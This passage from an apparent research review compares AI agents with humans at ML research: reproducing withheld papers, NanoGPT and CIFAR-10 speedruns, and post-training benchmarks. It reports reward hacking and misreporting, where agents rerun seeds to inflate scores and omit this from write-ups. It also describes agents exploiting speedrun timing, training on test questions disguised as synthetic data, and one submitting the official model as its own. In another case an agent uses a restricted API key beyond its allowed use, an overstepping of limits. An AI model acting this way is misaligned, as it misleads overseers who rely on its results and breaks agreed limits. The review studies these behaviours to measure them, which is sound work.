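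Keeping only the best result is less of a problem if it is done for both methods being compared. The SDPO paper reports the highest accuracy each method reached within the time limit, which should inflate the scores of GRPO and SDPO to a similar degree. The comparison becomes misleading when an agent takes the best of many runs for its own method but runs the baseline only once.

### How the agents described their results

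According to Owen and Bye, the agents' records show that both recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores and did them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out.

Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original and more useful than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the model's reasoning showed that it had borrowed from that work. Owen and Bye criticize the write-ups for what they left out and don't claim that they contained outright falsehoods.

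Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They are unsure whether to see it as deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. In all three cases, a company that uses such agents would have to check every result, and checking a training method can mean running the experiments again.

### Five withheld papers and one success

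InnovationEval covers one paper in depth, while *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) covers five on a much smaller total budget. The five papers all received special recognition at large machine-learning or language-processing conferences in 2025. Their topics are splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images with text when the queries change, explaining predictions about time series, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, and reusing past experience in reinforcement learning.

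Garikaparthi and colleagues tested their setup by putting each withheld method back into the code, and they reproduced the published scores with small deviations. Without this check, an agent could be unfairly faulted for missing a score that nobody could reach with the code it received. Each task runs on a single graphics processor for at most 24 hours. The five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, which mostly test the same method on different datasets or settings.

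An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A sub-task counts as complete if the agent produces a valid result, whether or not the result is good, so the agent usually had no valid result to compare.

The one successful run, on the time-series task, beat both the baseline and the original paper's solution. The same agent failed to beat the baseline in its other two attempts at that task, so it could not do this reliably. The true success rate is also very uncertain because there were only 15 runs. If the runs were independent, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%.

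Such an agent is more useful when its successes are easy to recognise. If a company can run an agent 15 times and verify the best result on fresh data, one success may be worth paying for. Finding a success takes much more work if each run comes with a persuasive write-up and a score inflated by reruns.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 and found a similar gap between what the agents could do occasionally and what they did reliably. All of these models are older than the ones in InnovationEval, so the success rate of 1 in 15 is probably out of date.

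Their main score for comparing tasks divides the agent's score by the published score and ignores the baseline, so it can be misleading. If the baseline scores 40 and the published method scores 50, an agent that returns the baseline unchanged gets 0.8, even though it has closed none of the gap.

*AIRS-Bench* (2026) is a broader collection of 20 tasks from state-of-the-art machine-learning papers. Agents had more successes on it but still usually fell short, beating the best human result on 4 tasks.

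### Conference competitions in 2025

An earlier test, *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), compared agents with the winners of seven research competitions from machine-learning conferences and workshops. The problems included predicting rainfall from satellite data and merging several language models into one. The agents started from a simple baseline and usually had five hours per attempt. Each agent's score was the share of the gap it closed between the baseline and the top human participant.

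The best agent, built on Google's gemini-exp-1206, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Most of that came from rainfall prediction, where it closed 43%. It averaged less than 4% on the other six competitions. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished below the baseline on average because it scored −95% on one attempt to make an image model forget part of its training data.

Zhang and colleagues ran each agent eight times per competition and reported the best attempt, so these figures overstate how well an agent does in a typical run. The competitions dated from 2022 to 2024, so the models' training data could also have included descriptions of some winning solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the winners' code may not have been public, which would have limited any advantage.

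More than a year before Epoch did, they also tried giving an agent the answer, using ideas from top participants' reports and leading papers. With these ideas, the agent, built on GPT-4o, closed an average of 3.5% of the gap, down from 5.4% without them. Results moved in opposite directions on different competitions. Rainfall prediction dropped from 47.5% to 12.3%, while the forgetting task rose from −18% to 6.8%, so the lower average isn't good evidence that human ideas do harm. But if the agent could easily carry out a good idea, the average should have gone up a lot.

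Zhang and colleagues also found that a language model's ratings of how innovative the solutions were had little to do with how well the solutions worked. This is a problem for using a second model to check the first model's write-ups, because a reviewer can't tell from the description of a clever mechanism whether the mechanism does anything.

Sol's 15% can't be compared directly with the 9.3% to judge how much agents have improved since 2025. The 9.3% is an average over seven problems, each measured against the winner of a contest, while Sol's 15% is measured against a single strong paper and adjusted for training time and reruns. Owen and Bye think that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

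### When the agent has to choose the measurement

All of these tests give the agent a metric to improve, but researchers often have to work out for themselves how to tell whether an experiment is succeeding. FrontierML, a benchmark that the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, includes this task.

According to *FrontierML*, a Radar Digital news report on the release, the benchmark has 25 open research problems. They cover areas including reinforcement learning, self-distillation, and pre-training language models without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change. An agent has 12 hours, access to H100 processors, and a collection of scientific papers and datasets. It must devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Synthetic Sciences then scores the finished model or method with an evaluation that the agent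 can't access.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average of the five models, at 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of the 25 problems.

A normalised score of 0.523 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent closed 52% of a gap. On Chi and colleagues' scale, for example, an agent gets 0.1 for returning the original code. The failure to reach the top level on any problem is easier to interpret, although how bad it is depends on how high Synthetic Sciences set that level. FrontierML is also a looser test of originality than InnovationEval, because its agents can search the scientific literature. This makes the test more realistic, since human researchers can do the same, but a good result might come from finding the right paper.

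### Papers chosen because they succeeded

The main weakness of this evidence is that each study uses only one or a few papers, chosen because their methods worked. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers that conferences had singled out and ended with five. Epoch picked a paper with a large gain. Benchmarks like these leave out projects that researchers abandoned.

A published method is therefore roughly comparable to an agent's luckiest run, since both are the best of many attempts. Suppose that one in ten projects by good researchers produces a gain as large as SDPO's. If we gave ten such researchers the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, about nine would fail to match SDPO, and we wouldn't conclude that they were unable to do research. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but the true rate is surely well below 100%. Sol's 15% shows that it didn't match an unusually successful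 project, but doesn't show that it did worse than a typical researcher would have.

The selection also helps the agents by giving them a problem on which a large improvement is known to be possible, along with working code and a metric that can detect the improvement. Choosing such a problem is a big part of a researcher's job. Using unpublished research makes it less likely that agents have seen the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* used this approach, and the original researchers rejected both papers that agents wrote on their questions. However, using unpublished research doesn't add the failed projects that the selection leaves out.

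With so few papers, the result also depends heavily on which ones the testers pick. SDPO relies on the unusual idea that a model can grade its own attempt after seeing what went wrong. An agent might find it much easier to match a method that combines two familiar techniques, and harder to match one that depends on months of careful tuning. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, and a wider set of papers would show how much of the 15% is specific to SDPO.

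## How close do agents come to human speed records for training small models?

Agents come much closer to matching human speed records than to matching the results of papers they haven't seen. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, whereas the best agent closed 15% of the gap to the result in Epoch's withheld paper. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day and took almost nine days to reach 82%.

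In this version of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using eight H100 processors and the same collection of web text. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. At a loss of 3.28, its predictions of the next token are about as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.

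The optimizer track of the same contest counts training steps instead of seconds. An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its weights. Contestants here can change only the optimizer, the initial weights, and hyperparameters such as the learning-rate schedule. An optimizer that takes longer to compute each step can still win if it needs fewer steps.

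### From 45 minutes to 81 seconds

Training took 45 minutes when the speedrun began in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. In May 2026 three Yale students submitted an 81.2-second run, which one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026).

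A METR note from April 2026 classifies the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas that contributors imported directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted with significant changes made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to roughly 31. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of training time counts equally, inventions supplied about 14% of the progress.

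METR also rated how non-obvious each change was. Together, shallow changes (such as upgrading a library or tuning a hyperparameter) and moderate ones (which take some expertise to adapt) made training about 21 times faster. Deeper changes accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The twelfth record, for example, got a 30% speedup, mostly from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently.

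The speedup factors don't capture the full value of the deep ideas. The third record introduced an optimizer called Muon, which developers later used to train the vastly larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Inventions became more common as the easy imports ran out. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, made with help from Claude Code, so the exact factors are somewhat uncertain.

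An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the 77 records. The agents were Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, all specialist systems built for this kind of research. Hiverge improved how the processors share work, Locus merged several operations into one kernel, Aster improved a kernel's use of memory, and Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter texts. Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

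METR rates all four agent-assisted records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It points out that four recent human records picked at random would look much the same, so the ratings don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody has disclosed how much the human partners steered the agents or how many attempts failed.

### Reproducing known records in 2025

The speedrun's history makes a convenient test because each record was followed by a known faster one. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks, in each of which an agent gets the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The score, called the fraction of speedup recovered, is the share of the gap between the two records that the agent closes.

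The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than 20% of the human speedups, according to the conference presentation of *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In some conditions they got hints, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a miniature paper about the change. Pseudocode helped the most, but even with detailed hints the agents struggled to reproduce the records. They did much worse still when they had to build each record on their own version of the previous one.

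Some of those failures occurred because three of the records relied on FlexAttention, which was too new for the models to know about. But the agents had descriptions of what changed, and a competent engineer with working code and pseudocode should usually be able to implement the changes.

### A human record with human help

A year later, agents beat the human record, though not on their own. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the optimizer track for two weeks in May. The agents trained the small model about 10,000 times, and Opus 4.7 reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with the human record of 2,990.

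The agents could read what human contestants posted, and they relied on it heavily. A central component of Opus 4.7's final method came from a human submission, which it found only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent after it stopped working. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or break an agent's fixation on one method.

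### 153 runs without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that access to human submissions was discouraging new ideas, so it ran its next experiment offline. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 processors. The agents started with the training script and sensible hyperparameters, and were told only that a better method existed.

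The starting script already uses Muon, so most of the agents' work consisted of improving it. For each matrix of weights, training produces a matrix of proposed changes, which is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon evens these out by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the strength x of each direction:

x → 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 and then 0.999. A strength of 0.1 reaches about 1 after five rounds. The weak directions then change the weights about as much as the strong ones, so the model also learns from signals that would have little effect in a plain update.

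To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on fixed random seeds that it couldn't change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose the margin so that a method with no real advantage would pass about once in a thousand tries. Under this rule the starting script needs 3,290 steps. The human mark is 2,600, so the gap is 690 steps, and Fable 5's best result works out as:

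(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The next table gives six of the models, with steps and running times from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap after 24 hours | Final share | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
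| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the rest of the run, or about 37 a day. It was still improving after a week, which is longer than most tests of agents last.

The final shares aren't a fair ranking, because Fable 5 ran three times as long as Opus 5. After 24 hours only 35 steps separated them, and two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps at that point, so the first day doesn't show which model is better. Prime Intellect did find that these two led the rest whether it compared all the models at equal time, number of experiments, or output tokens.

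These are also the best runs, because Prime Intellect usually launched at least three per model, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising. If the 54 steps are an average difference and the results are roughly normal, the standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs should beat a typical run by about 40 steps. A typical first day for Fable 5 would then close about 35% of the gap rather than 41%.

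The human result is less certain than the agents' results because it comes from a submission that the contest hadn't yet accepted and that didn't have to pass Prime Intellect's verification. The starting script counts as 3,250 steps on the public leaderboard and 3,290 under Prime Intellect's rule. If the human method also needed 40 more steps under that rule, the gap would shrink to 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 87% of it.

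The share of the gap closed also depends on the date of the human record. Working alone, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the record an open contest had reached by August 2026. Measured against the human record of 2,990 steps from May, it would have closed 188%. Contestants cut another 390 steps in the roughly three months between, perhaps partly by learning from the methods that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had found, which Prime Intellect had published.

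### What the strong runs did differently

Nearly all the models came up with the same successful ideas. They kept the learning rate high for longer, limited how large or small the weights and updates could get, scaled updates more carefully, and averaged the weights near the end of training. The difference between the models was in how they ran their experiments.

Much of the difference between weak and strong agents came from how they handled seed noise. Prime Intellect's margin implies that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so two equally good methods, each run once on a different seed, can easily differ by 0.002. A weak agent discards an idea when it sees the loss rise by that much. The stronger agents repeated borderline tests on three seeds, and ran all eight only when they had good reason to expect a record.

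The instructions included an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also discovered that training twice on the same seed gives slightly different losses, because the processors don't perform every calculation in the same order. This noise is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two methods on the same seed cancels most of the variation and can detect much smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

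The best agents also revisited their earlier decisions. After adding a new component, they removed the others one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new way of scaling the updates had made them useless. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a hyperparameter. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest reduced its step count by 31.

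Weaker agents treated a negative result as final, even when their own mistake had caused it. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful normalisation method because of bugs in its own scaling code.

Some agents reduced the number of training runs they needed by first doing experiments that took little compute. Kimi K3 wrote a small program to search for a better polynomial for Muon. The original polynomial left the singular values of Muon's updates between 0.68 and 1.13, while the new one brought them to within 0.1% of 1. When Kimi K3 trained with the new polynomial, the loss was slightly worse (3.289 instead of 3.287). The difference is small enough to be noise, but the loss did not improve, and the agent dropped the idea.

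Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps under Prime Agent, a harness that lets a model keep its own tools and data between experiments, and 2,974 under the developer's own harness. The 44-step difference is within the usual variation between two runs. *Prime Agent* (2026) compares harnesses for three models and likewise finds that the choice of harness has little effect on the final record compared with the noise.

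None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning ingredient resembles something already in the literature. Prime Intellect expected that removing internet access might help. It thinks the agents did become slightly more creative, but it was again surprised by the lack of novelty. It isn't sure whether the agents can't invent new methods or the speedrun doesn't require them.

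### A CIFAR-10 record and some loose rules

Fable 5 also broke the record for the CIFAR-10 speedrun. In July 2026, testers gave it the leading solution, which takes 1.98 seconds. Its best run cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement.

The main new idea was to start training on shrunken images, which take less compute to process, and switch to full size later. This is routine in speedruns on larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Fable 5 used some form of it in four of its five runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but didn't test it, and neither improved on the record. Opus 4.8 had mistakenly concluded that an existing solution already worked this way.

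The scoring software measured a 22% improvement for Fable 5, but this fell to 7.6% after the testers removed everything that exploited the way they measured time, such as moving work outside the timed part of the run. All three models exploited the timing, but Fable 5 did so more often and more inventively. It often did this after it had finished its legitimate work and the harness prompted it to keep going.

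Prime Intellect fixed the eight seeds and locked the verification script because agents in earlier runs had run extra tests until one passed the statistical check. After these changes, an automated monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. An agent's speed record therefore needs an independent rerun under strict rules before anyone should believe it, and both of these records had one.

### Nine targets instead of one

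A speedrun measures only speed, so it can't show whether an agent is good at improving training in general. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns Karpathy's small training program into nine contests. In six of them, agents try to minimise training time, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the number of updates, the computation per token or the training memory. The other three measure how much memory the finished model uses per request and how quickly it responds to short and long prompts.

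In every contest, the model must predict text about as well as the original program does. Each agent gets 100 experiments of up to ten minutes each on one A100 processor. Chen and colleagues ran six harnesses with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

With Opus 5, the agents' best results cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million, training time from 600 seconds to 210, and training memory from 44 gigabytes to under 0.4. The memory reduction is less impressive than it looks because Karpathy's program was designed to predict text well in a fixed time, not to save memory. Chen and colleagues give no human record for any of the nine targets, so the share of the gap that the agents closed can't be calculated.

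A very simple harness came second overall with both models. It keeps one program, tries one change at a time, and adopts whatever helps, yet it finished ahead of several harnesses that coordinate teams of agents or maintain elaborate trees of hypotheses. No harness won everywhere, and small differences mean little because each candidate ran with a single seed and training time was measured in 30-second intervals.

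Chen and colleagues catalogue 32 findings, many of them close to existing research. To save parameters, for example, the agents stored one block of the network and applied it eight times in a row, with a separate learned adjustment for each pass. Recent work on "looped" models uses the same principle, with a somewhat different adjustment.

These improvements carried over only partly to longer training. One program that an agent had optimised for ten-minute runs took 30 minutes to reach a quality that the original reached in nearly 48. But by 60 minutes the original was ahead, because the agent's version had lowered its learning rate too early to benefit from the extra time. In a new search aimed at quality over one-hour runs, an agent with the whole catalogue produced a model of the same size that beat the original at the end of the hour.

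### Why a record is easier to approach than an unseen paper

Agents can test ideas quickly in a speedrun. Prime Intellect's 10,000 training runs in May used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 each, while one run in the SDPO paper's science experiments took about 24. An agent can therefore test around 17 ideas in the speedrun with the compute needed to test one on SDPO. Each run also gives the agent a reliable score, because it is the same kind of measurement that decides the record and not a proxy.

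An agent can also close the gap to a NanoGPT record in small steps. The average record cut training time by about 4%, so an agent that finds half of the improvements gets roughly half of the credit. SDPO depends on one central idea, and an agent that doesn't think of it has to produce the whole gain some other way.

Most important, many of the ideas are already published, and a model can know them without internet access. Some models may also have seen speedrun submissions in training. METR lists this contamination as a reason for caution about the contest, and Prime Intellect's models had different knowledge cutoffs. Fable 5's 82% is good evidence that an agent can choose, combine and test known ideas for days without help, but much weaker evidence that an agent can find an idea nobody has published.

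Agents improve much less when the starting point already includes those known ideas. On the timed version of the speedrun, METR (2026) started agents from a record of March 2026, and the best of them gained 1–1.5% at a cost of up to \$10,000. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the AI company Intology that also uses the timed contest, agents recovered 9.3% of five months of human progress. The starting point can't explain the whole difference, because the agents in these two tests were mostly older than Fable 5 and had less than three days in Intology's test and five in METR's. But METR's history of the contest suggests it explains a good deal, since human contestants also made their fastest progress while there were still published methods to adopt.

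## Can agents post-train a model as well as its developer did?

Agents make progress at post-training, but on average they get less than halfway to the developers' own results. Most of the useful methods are public, as they are for the speedruns, so an agent should be able to do well by combining them skillfully. Agents have beaten the developers on a few narrow targets, mainly function calling, in which a model must write a command that another program can run.

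### Ten hours, one processor and 28 models

*PostTrainBench* uses four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Gemma-3-4B from Google. It pairs each with seven target benchmarks, for 28 combinations. For each combination, the agent gets ten hours on a single H100 and access to the internet, but no starter code, training data or hyperparameters. It can run the target benchmark's evaluation script as it works, but it must not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

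In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent gathered about 203,000 training examples from the internet, wrote a filter to remove any that overlapped with the test, and started training. The run hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was only 38% complete. The agent then trained on 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. With less than an hour left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The language-model calls for the session cost \$4.62.

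The overall score is a weighted average, in which targets with a narrower gap count for more:

weight of a target ∝ 1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

AIME and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) each get about 22% of the weight, while function calling gets 7%. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to its gap, so the share of the overall gap closed equals the unweighted average of the shares closed on the seven benchmarks. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper, averaged over the four base models.

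| Target | Base models | Opus 4.6 | Official models | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
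| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |

Without function calling, the average share falls from 36% to 27%.

### Answering in the right format

The 61% on GPQA is the second-best result, but it reflects almost no improvement in answering science questions. GPQA offers four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. The base models score only 8.5% because they often fail to give an answer in the required form. A model that learned only to name an option at random would close 60% of the gap. If we measure GPQA from 25% instead of 8.5%, Opus 4.6 closes about 5% of the gap, and its overall share falls from 36% to 28%.

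*PostTrainBench* also includes a stricter baseline: the base models prompted with a few solved examples, which average 18.1% without any training. Measured from this baseline, Opus 4.6 closed only 15% of the gap. It scored below the baseline on four of the seven targets, in some cases only slightly, and its overall lead came entirely from function calling.

The stricter baseline is a bit unfair to the agent, because getting a model to answer properly without examples is part of post-training, and the official models' scores include it too. But it is the easy part, and *PostTrainBench* predicts that agents will reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following. Getting to 50% probably requires distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning, or a new method.

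### From 9.9% to 27.9%

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% within about six months of the first result. The three models closed 6%, 22% and 36% of the gap to the official models.

Part of this rise comes from comparing Sonnet, the smaller and cheaper line, with Opus. Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.4%, so scores rose by about six points within each line from version 4.5 to 4.6, not thirteen. The series is also an unreliable basis for extrapolation, because the Sonnet figures come from single runs and Opus 4.5's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

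The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. The official models still score 51.1%, so the best agent closed 47% of the gap.

Scores that other groups report from their own runs don't belong in the same ranking. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written workflows for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. The workflows raised GPT-5.4's score under Codex from 23.2% to 26.9%. The benchmark's own run of GPT-5.4 scored 20.2%, so the difference between the two groups' runs without the workflows was almost as large as the improvement. *AutoTrainess* also used an H20, a processor with much less computing power than the H100.

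The workflows encode what human engineers know about training, so people deserve some of the credit for the 26.9%. The workflows helped a weaker model more, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1% to 19.6%. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several other systems have raised scores in a similar way, for example by organising the agent's search for data. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training tasks for the agent's own model to practise on, so that it needs less outside structure.

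### Better than Google at one thing

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scores 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3 to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. On GPQA, an agent's Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. That two-point gap is about nine of the 448 questions and could easily be luck, although *PostTrainBench* calls it a substantial gain.

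The function-calling results are possible because the agent and the developer had different goals. Google needed Gemma to chat, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, and had to compromise between these. The agent could spend all ten hours on function calling, which has a precise format and can be checked automatically. Nobody reported how well the agent's version of Gemma performed on other tasks.

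Over the whole benchmark, an agent produces 28 specialised models, seven from each base model, while the developers produced four general ones. A company that wanted to replace its post-training team would need the agent to produce one model that does everything, which is harder. In that respect, the 47% figure overstates the agents' ability.

In other respects, the comparison greatly disadvantages the agents. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and many iterations by expert teams, while an agent gets at most 70 GPU-hours per base model across all seven targets. All 28 sessions with Opus 4.6 together cost \$600–750 in language-model calls and up to about \$840 in processor time. As on AI4AI-Bench, no human experts attempted the task under the agents' limits.

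### Training on the test questions

Opus 4.6 also broke the rules most often, with 12 contamination flags in 84 runs (three attempts at each of the 28 combinations).

Contamination here means training on any part of the target benchmark, including its questions with different answers. Agents may look at the questions and may use similar datasets that don't overlap with the test. *PostTrainBench* describes four kinds of violation:

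- Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it directly. MiniMax M2.5 repeated GPQA's 448 questions ten times, with a comment in its code that the purpose was to overfit.
- Some copied test problems into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the function names and left the problems otherwise unchanged.
- Some wrote new data around the test. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed, by number, and generated examples aimed at those failures.
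- Some used public datasets that already contained problems derived from the test, which an agent could do by accident.

After its attempts at training had produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting Alibaba's official Qwen3-1.7B as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an access key for OpenAI's models that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. It acknowledged this restriction early in one session, but several hours later it used the key to generate training data.

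The benchmark uses a judge, a second agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex, to check the code from each run for violations. A flagged run gets the untouched base model's score. The judge can miss violations or flag legitimate runs, and it inspects only the agents' work. Nobody checked the developers' training data this way, though it may also contain test questions.

Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags were for HumanEval, on which it had only 12 runs. Unless some runs got more than one flag, the judge threw out two-thirds of those runs. The 24.7% in the table therefore averages a few valid results with many zero-progress scores, and is a poor guide to how well Opus 4.6 could do on HumanEval if it followed the rules.

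The flags also cast some doubt on the best result against a developer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which got Gemma to 89% on function calling, repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test questions in other runs. It may have done so by mistake, because the public dataset's "train" section holds the test questions. The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, because otherwise the run would have received the base score.

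*PostTrainBench* suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and was never flagged for cheating.

### When the agent chooses only the data

A low score on PostTrainBench can come from a bad idea or from a software bug that wasted five hours of the agent's time. To separate the two, *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) holds almost everything constant except the training data. The agent submits examples and picks a few settings from an approved list. A shared service then trains the model with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

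The base model is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is much larger than those in PostTrainBench. Each run has 16 hours and \$500 for training and sampling, and the agent can have Claude Opus 4.8 write worked solutions for the model to imitate. Four agents attempted six benchmarks: three sets of software-engineering tasks, one of command-line tasks, GPQA and AIME. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on the last three, while a different agent did best on each software set.

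In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), the agent later improved on its first valid attempt. That's a low bar, because the best of several attempts will often beat the first by luck.

Meng and colleagues put more weight on what happened after each run's best score. Of the 23 runs that continued past that point, 18 ended with a lower score and five matched their best. None could have ended higher, because the best score is by definition the highest. Including the one run that stopped at its best score, six of the 24 ended on their best. If each run had made five equally good attempts, about five of the 24 would have done so by chance. Later attempts therefore weren't clearly better than earlier ones, but these figures don't show that they were worse.

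The rules allow an agent to keep its best model, which limits the damage from a poor last attempt. Agents in the stronger runs did this. They also correctly diagnosed the base model's failures, checked their examples before training on them, and chose examples close to the behavior they wanted.

### Five subjects in one model

A developer also has to keep an improvement in one subject from damaging another. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tests this by having agents improve one model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code together. The agent searches Hugging Face for datasets and selects up to 40,000 training examples in each of five rounds. The training method is again fixed, apart from a few settings such as the learning rate. After each round the agent sees its model's results on one set of questions, but the reported scores come from a separate set it never sees,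 to keep it from training on the test questions.

Three agents worked on three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average change over all base models and subjects, using the round that did best on the visible questions.

| Agent | Change in points | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | +2.3 | +9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | +0.6 | +3.1% |
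| DeepSeek V4 Flash (CheetahClaw) | −0.3 | +2.9% |

DeepSeek's agent lowered the models' scores on average when the change is measured in points, but raised them when it is measured as a percentage of the starting score. The results differ because the second average gives a lot of weight to subjects that started low, where a few points are a large percentage. The average in points is safer to rely on.

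Even Opus 5's gain of 2.3 points came mostly from Ministral-3-3B, which improved by about five points, while Olmo-3-7B ended up roughly where it began. The largest single improvement was Ministral's rise from 23.7% to 38.5% on medical questions. Some of that rise was also due to format, because the base model often failed to finish with an option letter.

Mathematics scores usually fell. With Opus 5 as the agent, Qwen3-4B gained 6.9 points on code but lost 4.4 on mathematics. Olmo lost 16 points in mathematics with DeepSeek's agent, even in the agent's best round for the subject. Qwen and Olmo were already good at mathematics, so training on the public data may have done them more harm than good. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral started at only 39% and its score also fell.

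Further rounds didn't reliably help. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and base model, the best round on the visible questions was not the last. That is about what we'd expect if the later rounds made the models neither better nor worse overall, since the last of five equally good rounds would be the best only one time in five.

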